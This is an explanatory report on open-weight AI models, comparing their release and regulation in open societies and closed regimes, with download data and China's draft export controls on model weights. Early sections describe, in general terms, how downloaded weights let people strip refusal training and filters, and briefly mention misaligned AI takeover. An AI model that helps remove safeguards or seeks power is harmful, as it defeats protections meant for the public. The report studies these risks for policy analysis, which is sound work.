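# Open-weight AI models in open and closed political systems

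## What open-weight models are and why open societies are said to be more exposed

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone may download, alter and run on their own computer. Most people instead use AI through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, which sends their questions to a model running in the company's data centre. These are hosted models, and their weights stay with the developer. Many writers call them "closed" models, but that term is confusing in a discussion that also covers closed political systems.

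A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. They are close to random at the start of training. Software then feeds the model enormous quantities of text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. After many rounds, the developer has a large file of numbers that is, for practical purposes, the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of these numbers, or parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the development cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs very little, and anyone who has a copy and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission.

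Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and code private, so outsiders can use and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Many developers also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but for questions of risk, who has the weights matters more than what the licence says. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such licences bind anyone who wants to ignore them, and cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

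Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a minority language. Safeguards are the training and the filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. The refusal training is part of the weights, while the filters are usually separate programs that check what users send and what the model returns. With a hosted model, the filters run on the developer's machines. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out and can use fine-tuning to undo the refusal training, often cheaply. Safeguards on hosted models can also fail, though the developer has a chance of noticing. Users sometimes write prompts that get past the refusal training, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*,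 note that some developers sell fine-tuning of their hosted models as a service, which can weaken safeguards in much the same way as fine-tuning downloaded weights.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that hosts its own model can see how people use it and block those who misuse it. CBS News reports, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, that Anthropic disclosed uses of its model Claude that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. If it had published Claude's weights and the same people had run them on their own hardware, it would not have seen the requests or had any accounts to close. It could still have trained a safer version, but anyone with the original weights could have kept using them.

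So the developer can no longer monitor use, cut off a user or recall the model. The loss of monitoring is the least complete of the three, because many people run open-weight models on rented cloud computers or through companies that specialise in serving them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the specialised hosts know which models they serve and could watch for misuse in coordination with the developer. People who run the model at home or on a private cluster would avoid this monitoring.

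The release of an open-weight model is irreversible because there is no central copy to switch off. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for casual users. But anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it and post it elsewhere. In 2023, Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the weights were soon circulating freely.

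No major participant in the debate disputes that developers lose control of weights once they are published. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which a large group of technology companies signed that July in defence of open release, concedes this and also that modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories, some of whom sell the chips and cloud computing on which open-weight models run, argue that a ban is the wrong response because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which also has a commercial stake because it sells hosted models, replied a few days later. He also opposes a ban, but he doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He is worried about biology, where an attacker with a capable enough model might weaponise a virus quickly, while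 a defence against it would take years to organise.

Weights that a company keeps private can still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues warn that security at AI companies may not stop the most capable attackers, though they knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Stolen weights carry the same dangers as published ones, but a company can spend money to prevent theft, while publication deliberately makes the weights available to everyone.

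### Open models and open societies

In this report, an open society is a state with competitive elections, independent courts, free expression and legal limits on government. A closed regime is a state whose rulers face no effective electoral or legal check and can restrict information and business at will. Many countries fall between the two, but the argument about exposure concerns the extremes.

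The openness of a model and the openness of a state are separate properties. One describes what a developer did with a file and the other describes how a country is governed, and all four combinations exist:

| | Developer in an open society | Developer in a closed regime |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight model** | Llama 4 (Meta, United States) | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, China) |
| **Hosted model** | Claude 4 (Anthropic, United States) | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, China) |

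Alibaba is better known for its open-weight Qwen models, but it offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only through its own services. The same company, under the same political system, can release the weights of some models and withhold those of others.

Open weights may help people who live under a closed regime, and an open society may still have good reasons to regulate them. People on both sides of the debate nonetheless conflate the openness of a model with the openness of a society. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation treats downloadable models as a tool of political liberty in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy. A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model leaves a record on a company's servers, which a government may demand or a spy may steal. She can avoid this by running a model on her own laptop, though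 Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for much of this work. His argument can easily lead to the view that anyone who wants to restrict open weights is siding with the censors. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* objects that the alternative to unrestricted release is regulation by accountable, elected governments.

### The exposure argument

The argument that open societies are uniquely exposed to open-weight models is a chain of six claims:

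1. Open societies allow developers to publish weights.
2. Anyone in an open society can obtain the published weights.
3. Anyone who has obtained them can alter them, and in particular can remove the safeguards.
4. Anyone can run the altered model.
5. The harm that results falls on open societies.
6. Closed regimes can break the chain somewhere along its length, and open societies cannot.

The claims that anyone can obtain, alter and run a model together describe proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it before. "Anyone" is an overstatement in all three. Altering a model takes some skill, and running a large one takes hardware that few households own, so the number of people who can do these things depends on the model and the year.

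The first reason listed, that open societies allow release, explains less of their exposure than its position suggests. Weights cross borders as easily as any other file. If the United States forbade its own companies to publish weights, Americans could still download Kimi K3, and firms in China already publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Companies build on foreign weights too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes how Rakuten, a Japanese company, built what was then Japan's largest model on weights from DeepSeek, with some funding from a Japanese government programme. An open society is exposed if anyone, anywhere, releases a capable model that its people can obtain, and its own rules on release only partly determine whether that happens.

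Even if the first five claims are all true, they show only that open societies are harmed, not that they are "uniquely" exposed. A resident of Shanghai can, on the face of it, also download a model, strip its safeguards and use it to defraud people. If that happens as often in Shanghai as in Chicago, open-weight models are a problem for every country, regardless of its form of government. Only the sixth claim, that closed regimes can break the chain where open societies cannot, compares the two, so anyone who wants to defend "uniquely exposed" has to defend that claim as well as the other five.

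It is also the hardest of the six to pin down, because each of its two halves can mean several things. One half concerns closed regimes. A government that can restrict business at will could order its companies to stop publishing weights, block the websites that carry them, or punish people who run unapproved models. But it might not use these powers, and stopping publication at home would not keep foreign weights out. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July 2026 speech Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for ensuring security and controllability. Webster argues that the Chinese government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. A closed regime might also shield its own population while letting its companies publish for the rest of the world, which would reduce its own exposure and increase that of open societies.

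Open societies already forbid people to share some files. They punish the distribution of child sexual abuse material, and few people think them less open for it. The other half of the claim, that open societies cannot break the chain, is therefore too strong if it means that their governments may never impose such a ban. It is more defensible if it means that an open society could not enforce a ban on model weights well enough to matter without searching private computers and monitoring private traffic on a scale that its courts and voters would reject. That may be right, but it is a claim about enforcement and its consequences, and it does not follow from the definition of an open society.

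Exposure here means the chance that a society suffers harm through open-weight models, given who can get them, what they can do and how well the society defends itself. A ruler's loss of control over critics does not count as harm to the society merely because the ruler dislikes it. To the rulers of a closed regime, Gladstein's dissident with a private model on her laptop is a threat, and perhaps a worse one than a fraudster. If exposure were judged by what rulers fear, open weights might expose closed regimes more than open societies.

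### Exposed to what

Three dangers tend to travel together under the heading of open-weight risk, and the chain fits them unequally.

The six claims seem to be about the danger of people misusing open models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says people may use them for scams, disinformation, deepfake pornography and support for cyberattacks, among other things, and others add biological weapons. The person responsible is a criminal or terrorist who lacks the means to train a model and needs someone else's.

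A closed regime's control over its own population counts for less against hostile states, because policing what citizens download does little to stop a foreign government. That government can avoid the cost of designing a model from scratch by taking a published one, as CSET also notes, and for a poor government the saving may be large. A powerful government can build its own models. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian state will build models stronger than America's and use them for military superiority or repression, and he thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the models have open weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

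Misaligned AI takeover means that an AI system with goals its makers did not intend gains lasting power over people. Unlike the other two, it does not require any human to want the harm. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* considers takeover and human misuse separately and finds misuse the more troubling risk from open weights. Kapoor and colleagues exclude takeover from their analysis as speculative. The exposure argument is hard to apply to takeover because it claims that the harm falls on open societies, and it is not obvious why an AI system that had taken power would leave closed regimes alone.

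Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If an open-weight model gives accurate information about a virus that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on public websites, the model has added little risk, even if its answer looks alarming. To assess the marginal risk for any of these dangers, an analyst has to say what the danger is, how large it was before the release and what defences already exist, and then ask what has changed and whether new defences could keep up.

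A release may add a good deal of risk compared with web search, but much less compared with a hosted model that people can already trick into answering. The capability lag, which is the time it takes an open-weight model to match a hosted model's performance, matters partly for this reason. Bengio and colleagues warn that judging each release only by the risk it adds to the one before can allow a large increase in total risk, because small increases that are each acceptable can add up.

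Marginal risk can also differ between countries, in the opposite direction to the one the exposure argument suggests. Where censors have taken down websites about the virus, a downloaded model with the same information adds more than it does where anybody can look it up. Considering only access to information, a release could raise the risk more in a closed regime than in an open society, provided that people in the closed regime can get the file.

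## Who publishes model weights and why

The exposure argument begins with the claim that open societies allow developers to publish weights. People who make this claim often assume that free countries tend to share their technology while unfree ones keep it to themselves. If so, most of the open-weight models that people download should come from open societies, and until early 2025 most of them did.

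### What the download counts show

Nobody knows how many copies of a model are in use, because a copy on a private computer leaves no public record. Researchers count downloads from Hugging Face instead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Its main comparisons also exclude models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. Before late 2022, American developers accounted for more than 60% of downloads. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%.

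Both shares are low because more than half of the downloads in this count are credited to individuals and online groups with no clear nationality. Many of them repackage other people's models. When a hobbyist shrinks a Qwen model to fit on a laptop and posts the result, downloads of that version are credited to the hobbyist, not Alibaba. The count also includes models that make or classify images, so we can't conclude much from it about chatbots in particular.

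Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, follow only language models, about 1,500 of them, and assign each to the region where its developer has its headquarters. Their cumulative totals start in November 2023:

| Developer's region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

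Chinese models took the lead in downloads in late July 2025. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model file, so a company whose testing software fetches the same small model every night adds a download each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. They also leave out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope in China. Their method changed around the time Chinese models took the lead, because they removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not afterwards. They treated American and Chinese models the same way, so I don't expect this change to explain who leads, but it may exaggerate how fast the gap grew.

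China's lead in this count comes largely from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Meta's Llama models account for 476 million of the American downloads. Without these two families, American developers would be slightly ahead, with about 250 million downloads to about 210 million. Download counts are also a poor guide to danger, because about three quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far less capable than models like Kimi K3. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek has nearly half of the downloads.

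In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%. *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi*, an article on a Turkish technology site, gives the American share as 36.5%. It also credits Hugging Face with the claim that Chinese open models have passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, but Hugging Face's report does not contain that figure. The figure, which is almost nine times Lambert and Brand's total for China, also appears on CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. It may include other websites and other kinds of model, but nobody can check it because CGTN gives no source or method.

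Global Times, another state outlet, reports in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that Qwen had 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. It cites an August 2026 report by Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand recorded about 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026. Unless monthly downloads more than tripled soon afterwards, the two counts must cover different things.

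### Who uses the models

Some researchers have looked for signs of use instead. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Lambert and Brand examined the ten busiest open-weight models on OpenRouter each month and found that the Chinese share of the text these models processed rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter as a measure because it has few users, who tend to go there for models that are hard to buy elsewhere. Its records also exclude models that organizations run on their own machines.

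In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific papers for model names and trained software to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. Papers that rely on a single family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to choose one. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these papers used an open-weight family, and Chinese models made up about 60% of that use. The shares held by Llama and Mistral had fallen since 2025.

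Much of this growth comes from China itself. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that a paper with a Chinese institution had a 37% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9% for a paper with no visible link to China. Papers from Chinese institutions were no more likely than others to use open-weight models from elsewhere, so a general preference for open models does not explain the difference. The estimates exclude papers whose authors' countries Dunivin could not establish, and those papers used open-weight models more often. Published research also trails current practice by months. Still, scientists outside China seem to have moved to Chinese models much less than one would expect from the download totals.

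### The leading models of 2026

China's lead among the most capable open-weight models is clearer. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) examined a leaderboard on which people choose the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The only other non-Chinese model in the top 25 came from Mistral, a French company. Developers can tune their models to please the voters, as Meinhardt and colleagues warn, but a gap this wide would take a lot of tuning.

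Chinese companies continued to release leading open-weight models in 2026. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and GLM-5.3 among the strongest in September. GLM-5.3 and its predecessor GLM-5.2 come from Z.ai, a start-up formerly called Zhipu AI. DeepSeek released V4 in the same year. Xiaomi, better known for phones, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27% of the open-weight traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter. Global Times, again citing Hugging Face, reports that the largest leading Chinese release had at least 754 billion parameters in each of the seven months of 2026 it covered, while the largest leading American release had fewer than 130 billion in five of them.

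The very best models remain hosted. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks models by a composite of test scores, and on 1 September 2026 the top four were hosted and the next four had open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on their own servers. Plenty of developers in open societies do publish weights, but they tend to publish smaller models than their best, or to be further from the frontier:

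- OpenAI published two gpt-oss models in August 2025 and kept its flagships hosted. They were popular: Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's monthly downloads soon exceeded those of everything Mistral had ever released.
- Nvidia, which sells the chips that most models run on, publishes the Nemotron family. It had about 31 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026.
- Mistral publishes Medium 3.5 under a licence that restricts use by companies with large revenues.
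- A public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, training data and code of a national model, which is far more than any of the leading Chinese developers disclose.

OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) argues that free American models will give undecided countries a reason to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". This treats publishing weights, supposedly a habit of open societies, as a strategy against a closed regime that already publishes them. The argument also suits OpenAI, which wants foreign governments as customers.

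### Closed regimes other than China

Developers in closed regimes other than China also publish model weights. The United Arab Emirates has published weights for years, most visibly the Falcon models from a government research institute in Abu Dhabi. In Russia, the internet company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber have both released weights. So neither government has a general rule against publication.

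Few people seem to use Emirati or Russian open-weight models. Neither country is among the leaders in Longpre and colleagues' download data, although 0.2% of downloads was enough for a place in the most recent year. Some of their models may be among the uploads with no clear nationality, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. Canada and Italy are missing from the same lists, so these absences don't show that autocracy is the cause. A country needs chips, money and skilled researchers to train a model that many people want, and most countries, democratic or autocratic, lack at least one of these.

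### Why Chinese developers publish

A developer that is behind has good reasons to give its model away. Few customers will pay full price for the fourth-best hosted model, but many will try a free one. The developer gains users and a reputation, and outsiders improve the model at their own expense. Meinhardt and colleagues report that researchers at Chinese companies value open release as a way to gain credibility abroad. If catching up is the main motive, a company can be expected to stop publishing its best models once it is ahead. Kimi K3 came close to being a test of this prediction. The Wire China reports that within a day of its release the model had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for coding websites, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. But leading one leaderboard doesn't make a model the best overall, and no Chinese company has yet had to decide whether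 to publish the weights of a model that is.

Scarce chips could also push developers to publish their weights. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. A company that hosts a popular model needs many chips to serve its users, whereas the users of an open-weight model supply their own. Chinese developers do economise on computing. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. Scarcity explains why a company would build an efficient model, but the company could still keep that model to itself. Alibaba also fits the theory poorly, because it has a large cloud business and has published more models than DeepSeek or Moonshot. A change in chip supply would provide better evidence. If Chinese companies got all the chips they wanted and kept publishing, scarcity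 could not be the main reason.

### Did American chip controls cause the shift?

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined whether programmers responded to four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and three rounds of export controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Around each event they counted "forks" on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A programmer who forks a project copies it into their own account, usually to change it or build on it.

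Jin and colleagues compared the change in forks among Chinese and American programmers, both for projects related to language models and for other projects. Subtracting the difference for other projects from the difference for language-model projects should remove the effect of anything that affected all Chinese programming at the time, such as a holiday. Around the four events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

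The weakest part of the design is the method for identifying Chinese programmers. Jin and colleagues didn't have their locations, so they assigned forks by time of day, with those up to hour 17 going to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study does too, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Events other than the controls could also have raised interest in language models. For example, DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the same month as the last round of controls.

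A larger problem is that forks measure what programmers use, not what companies publish. A surge in copying after an export control might mean that Chinese programmers feared losing access to American services, but it would not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba published weights because of the controls. Jin and colleagues show only that the number of Chinese open models released rose quickly after 2022, the year ChatGPT set off a boom in language models everywhere.

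Jin and colleagues also found that, relative to American researchers, Chinese researchers wrote more papers on doing AI with less computing after the 2022 controls. This makes sense as a response to scarcity, but the comparison uses numbers of papers, and China's output of AI papers was growing faster than America's anyway. Jin and colleagues write only that the controls are "associated with" the growth of open AI in China. The study offers some evidence that the controls changed what programmers did, but it doesn't show that the controls caused companies to release weights, only that the timing fits.

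### Distrust abroad and pressure at home

A foreign company may refuse to send its data to a server in Hangzhou but be happy to run DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. Publishing the weights would then be the easiest way for a Chinese developer to reach customers who distrust its hosted service. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies refer to the Chinese models in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from mentioning Chinese models. This looks like distrust of anything Chinese, including open weights, rather than of hosted services in particular. If distrust of hosted services is driving release, Chinese developers that depend on foreign customers should publish more than those that sell mainly at home.

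The evidence for competition within China is better, because several companies changed course in quick succession. Baidu's chief executive had been one of the country's most prominent defenders of hosted models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and that June Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. According to Hugging Face, Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent released eight to nine times as many as before. MiniMax, which had also favoured hosted models, turned to open release too. Licences also became looser. DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3, but it let people do almost anything with R1.

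Competition explains the rush to publish weights after DeepSeek better than the other theories do, though it does not explain why DeepSeek published first. DeepSeek was giving away an excellent model, which made it harder for its rivals to charge for mediocre ones. Chips had already been scarce for more than two years, and foreigners' distrust of Chinese servers was not new either.

Finally, the Chinese state encourages open release. The Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source communities, and the 2025 "AI Plus" policy aimed for a thriving open-source ecosystem. In July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China reports. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that state support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight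 models, though it is not the only cause, and they doubt that this support is guaranteed to last. China's draft export controls are one reason for doubt.

Government encouragement alone cannot explain the timing. Baidu kept its models hosted for most of the period covered by the Five-Year Plan, and Xi's speech came 18 months after R1. Open political systems encourage open weights too. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan favoured them, but the leading American companies continued to host their best models. Records of subsidies or private instructions would be better evidence than speeches. For instance, they might show whether companies that published weights got cheaper computing from local governments than companies that did not.

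### Market position or regime type?

Alibaba and Meta have both changed their approach to releasing model weights. Alibaba overtook Meta as the most downloaded developer of open-weight language models in September 2025, but that same year it offered its flagship, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. This is consistent with companies publishing weights to catch up, then charging for access once they have something to sell. But Alibaba has continued to publish the weights of strong models, including Qwen 3.8 in August 2026.

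Meta did the opposite of what the theory predicts, which is that companies give their models away when they are far behind. It published Llama when it was a serious competitor. After the disappointing Llama 4, its share of open-weight traffic on OpenRouter fell from a peak of 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, yet its next flagship, Muse Spark, was a hosted model. In August 2026 it returned to open release with a separate model, Muse Glimmer.

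Whether a company publishes its model weights may depend on what it sells, not just on whether it leads or lags its competitors. Nvidia earns money when people run models on its chips, and Alibaba when they rent its cloud computers, so both can profit from a model they give away. Anthropic sells access to the model itself and would be giving away its main product. Meta sells advertising, so it could publish its weights or keep them closed, and it has roughly done both. What a company sells fits these cases better than regime type does, though it is easy to fit an explanation based on incentives to a handful of companies after the fact.

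Regime type cannot explain why Baidu, Alibaba or Meta changed course, because the regimes stayed the same. It might still affect how willing companies are to publish, but the available evidence can't isolate its effect. The United States and China account for about 92% of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, and they differ not only in their political systems but also in their access to chips, their distance from the frontier and how far foreign customers trust them. With only one large closed regime to study, there is no way to hold those other differences constant. China's example shows that closed regimes can publish capable models, but not that they are generally more willing to do so than open societies. A few strong releases from the Emirates or Russia would be better evidence on that question than more downloads of Qwen.

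## How governments can stop a release before it happens

A government has its best chance of keeping a model's weights out of circulation before the developer uploads them, because afterward it has to track down copies. The exposure argument rests on the assumption that closed regimes can stop a release at this point and open societies cannot. China, the United States and the European Union all have laws relevant to publishing weights, and in 2026 China began writing export rules specifically for large models.

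### The Commerce Ministry's meetings with developers

In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met leading AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks reportedly covered both hosted and open-weight models. Two of Reuters' three unnamed sources said the limits might apply only to future models. Webster discusses the report in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

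Later that month, the Financial Times published a more detailed account, which the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 relayed in *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」*. The ministry was considering limits on foreign downloads of weights and on the transfer of important training data abroad. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through the cloud. The ministry also wanted to stop Western companies from buying Chinese start-ups. Some technology companies objected that the stricter proposals would slow down Chinese AI.

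The ministry did not need a new law to do any of this. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a legal guide for Chinese exporters, explains that the Foreign Trade Law lets the ministry temporarily restrict exports of a technology not on any existing list if the State Council (China's cabinet) approves. So the government could probably have held back Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that month. Webster infers from the absence of limits that officials were not worried enough about security risks to block open weights.

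### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It contains draft additions to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted, and a duty to register exports of those same technologies. The registration duty took effect the same day.

China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports dates from 2001. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. In 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, the Chinese government added recommendation algorithms. The new draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by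 the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

The restricted list includes the core technology of large models: the weights, important intermediate versions from training, source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training or operation more efficient. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations of computing to train it.
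2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces the first threshold to a US executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. It reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached that threshold. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

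The parameter test is the one that covers Chinese models today. Because these models use only a small part of their network at a time, training compute understates their capability, but total parameter count does not. ChinaTalk names four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. A developer could stay under the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the industry is moving toward larger models. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

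The ranking test is much vaguer. It covers rankings in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, whether for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. The ministries have not said which leaderboards count. A small, cheap model that is popular with programmers could therefore be a restricted technology.

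A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times combines this entry with the size test, as if a model had to meet both. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists them separately, and ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal also treat each of the three tests as sufficient on its own. On their reading, which is probably right, a two-trillion-parameter model needs a licence regardless of its training data.

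### The treatment of open release

*商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reproduces the questions and answers that the Commerce Ministry published with the announcement. The ministry makes two concessions to open release. The controls would not cover AI technology that is already public through open-sourcing or an academic paper. For companies that want to open-source a restricted technology, the ministry proposes "automatic authorization" and similar conveniences, so that in most cases they could export it as soon as they had filed a report.

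In other cases, the ministry asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a Chinese model through an app or a programming interface receives only its answers, so the company needs no licence. Giving the customer the weights to run abroad is an export, even if the company keeps all its intellectual property. A company that runs the model on its own cloud abroad is also exporting it, but could get automatic authorization.

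Nobody outside the ministry knows how automatic authorization would work. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, China has used automatic licences for goods since 2004 but has no procedure for technology. For goods, the wait is usually ten working days.

An ordinary technology licence takes longer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes a two-step procedure in which local officials have 30 working days to decide whether the exporter may negotiate with a foreign buyer, and the ministry then has 15 working days to decide on the signed contract. The procedure was designed for selling a factory process to a foreign firm, and it makes little sense for an open release, which has no buyer and no contract. A developer would still have to use it if automatic authorization turned out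 to be slow or unavailable.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) still referred to the additions as proposals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article, posted on 3 December, also calls the announcement a consultation draft, although it may predate the deadline. There is no sign of a final catalogue by 3 December. Until one takes effect, developers have to register but do not need the new licences.

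### Two large releases and a small one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the second test, and its early lead on a coding leaderboard suggests that it also met the third. But Moonshot published the weights before October, so under the draft they would count as public technology, and Moonshot could keep distributing them without a licence.

Xing4.1-Preview is an example of a smaller model. China Telecom, a state-owned company, trained it on 8,192 Huawei chips and published the weights, as unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported in late November. It has 285 billion parameters, with 17 billion of them active at a time. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By that rule, China Telecom would have needed nearly 1,000 trillion tokens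 to reach 10^26 operations, but developers usually report tens of trillions. The model therefore fails the first two tests by a wide margin, and only a top-ten ranking could bring it under the main entry.

However, a model with fewer than two trillion parameters won't necessarily escape. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also below that size, but Colville found it in first place on OpenRouter's list of the most-used models. Chinese state media cite that list as a sign of a model's popularity abroad, so officials might accept it as a ranking.

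| | Kimi K3 | Xing4.1-Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^26 operations** | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| **Two trillion parameters** | Yes | No | No |
| **Global top ten** | Probably | No known ranking | Yes, if OpenRouter counts |
| **Would the main entry cover a first release?** | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |

The exemption is hardest to apply to a model that is finished but not yet published, such as a successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3. It covers only technology that is already public, so the new weights would be restricted until the upload made them public. The ministry seems to treat the upload as an export that needs automatic authorization, but the draft does not explain when a company must apply, how long officials may take or on what grounds they may refuse.

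Moonshot might try to avoid the problem by publishing the weights on a Chinese website first, then arguing that they were already public when it posted them on Hugging Face. The ministry could reply that foreigners can download from the Chinese website too, so the first upload was the export. Either reading seems possible.

The ranking test has a similar gap. Akin notes that the test uses a model's ranking at the time of export, but an unreleased model has no users and no place on a public leaderboard. Officials would have no ranking to use if a developer published the weights on the first day, but they might have several if it first offered the model as a hosted service for a few weeks. A popular model would then be harder to publish than an unknown one with the same abilities.

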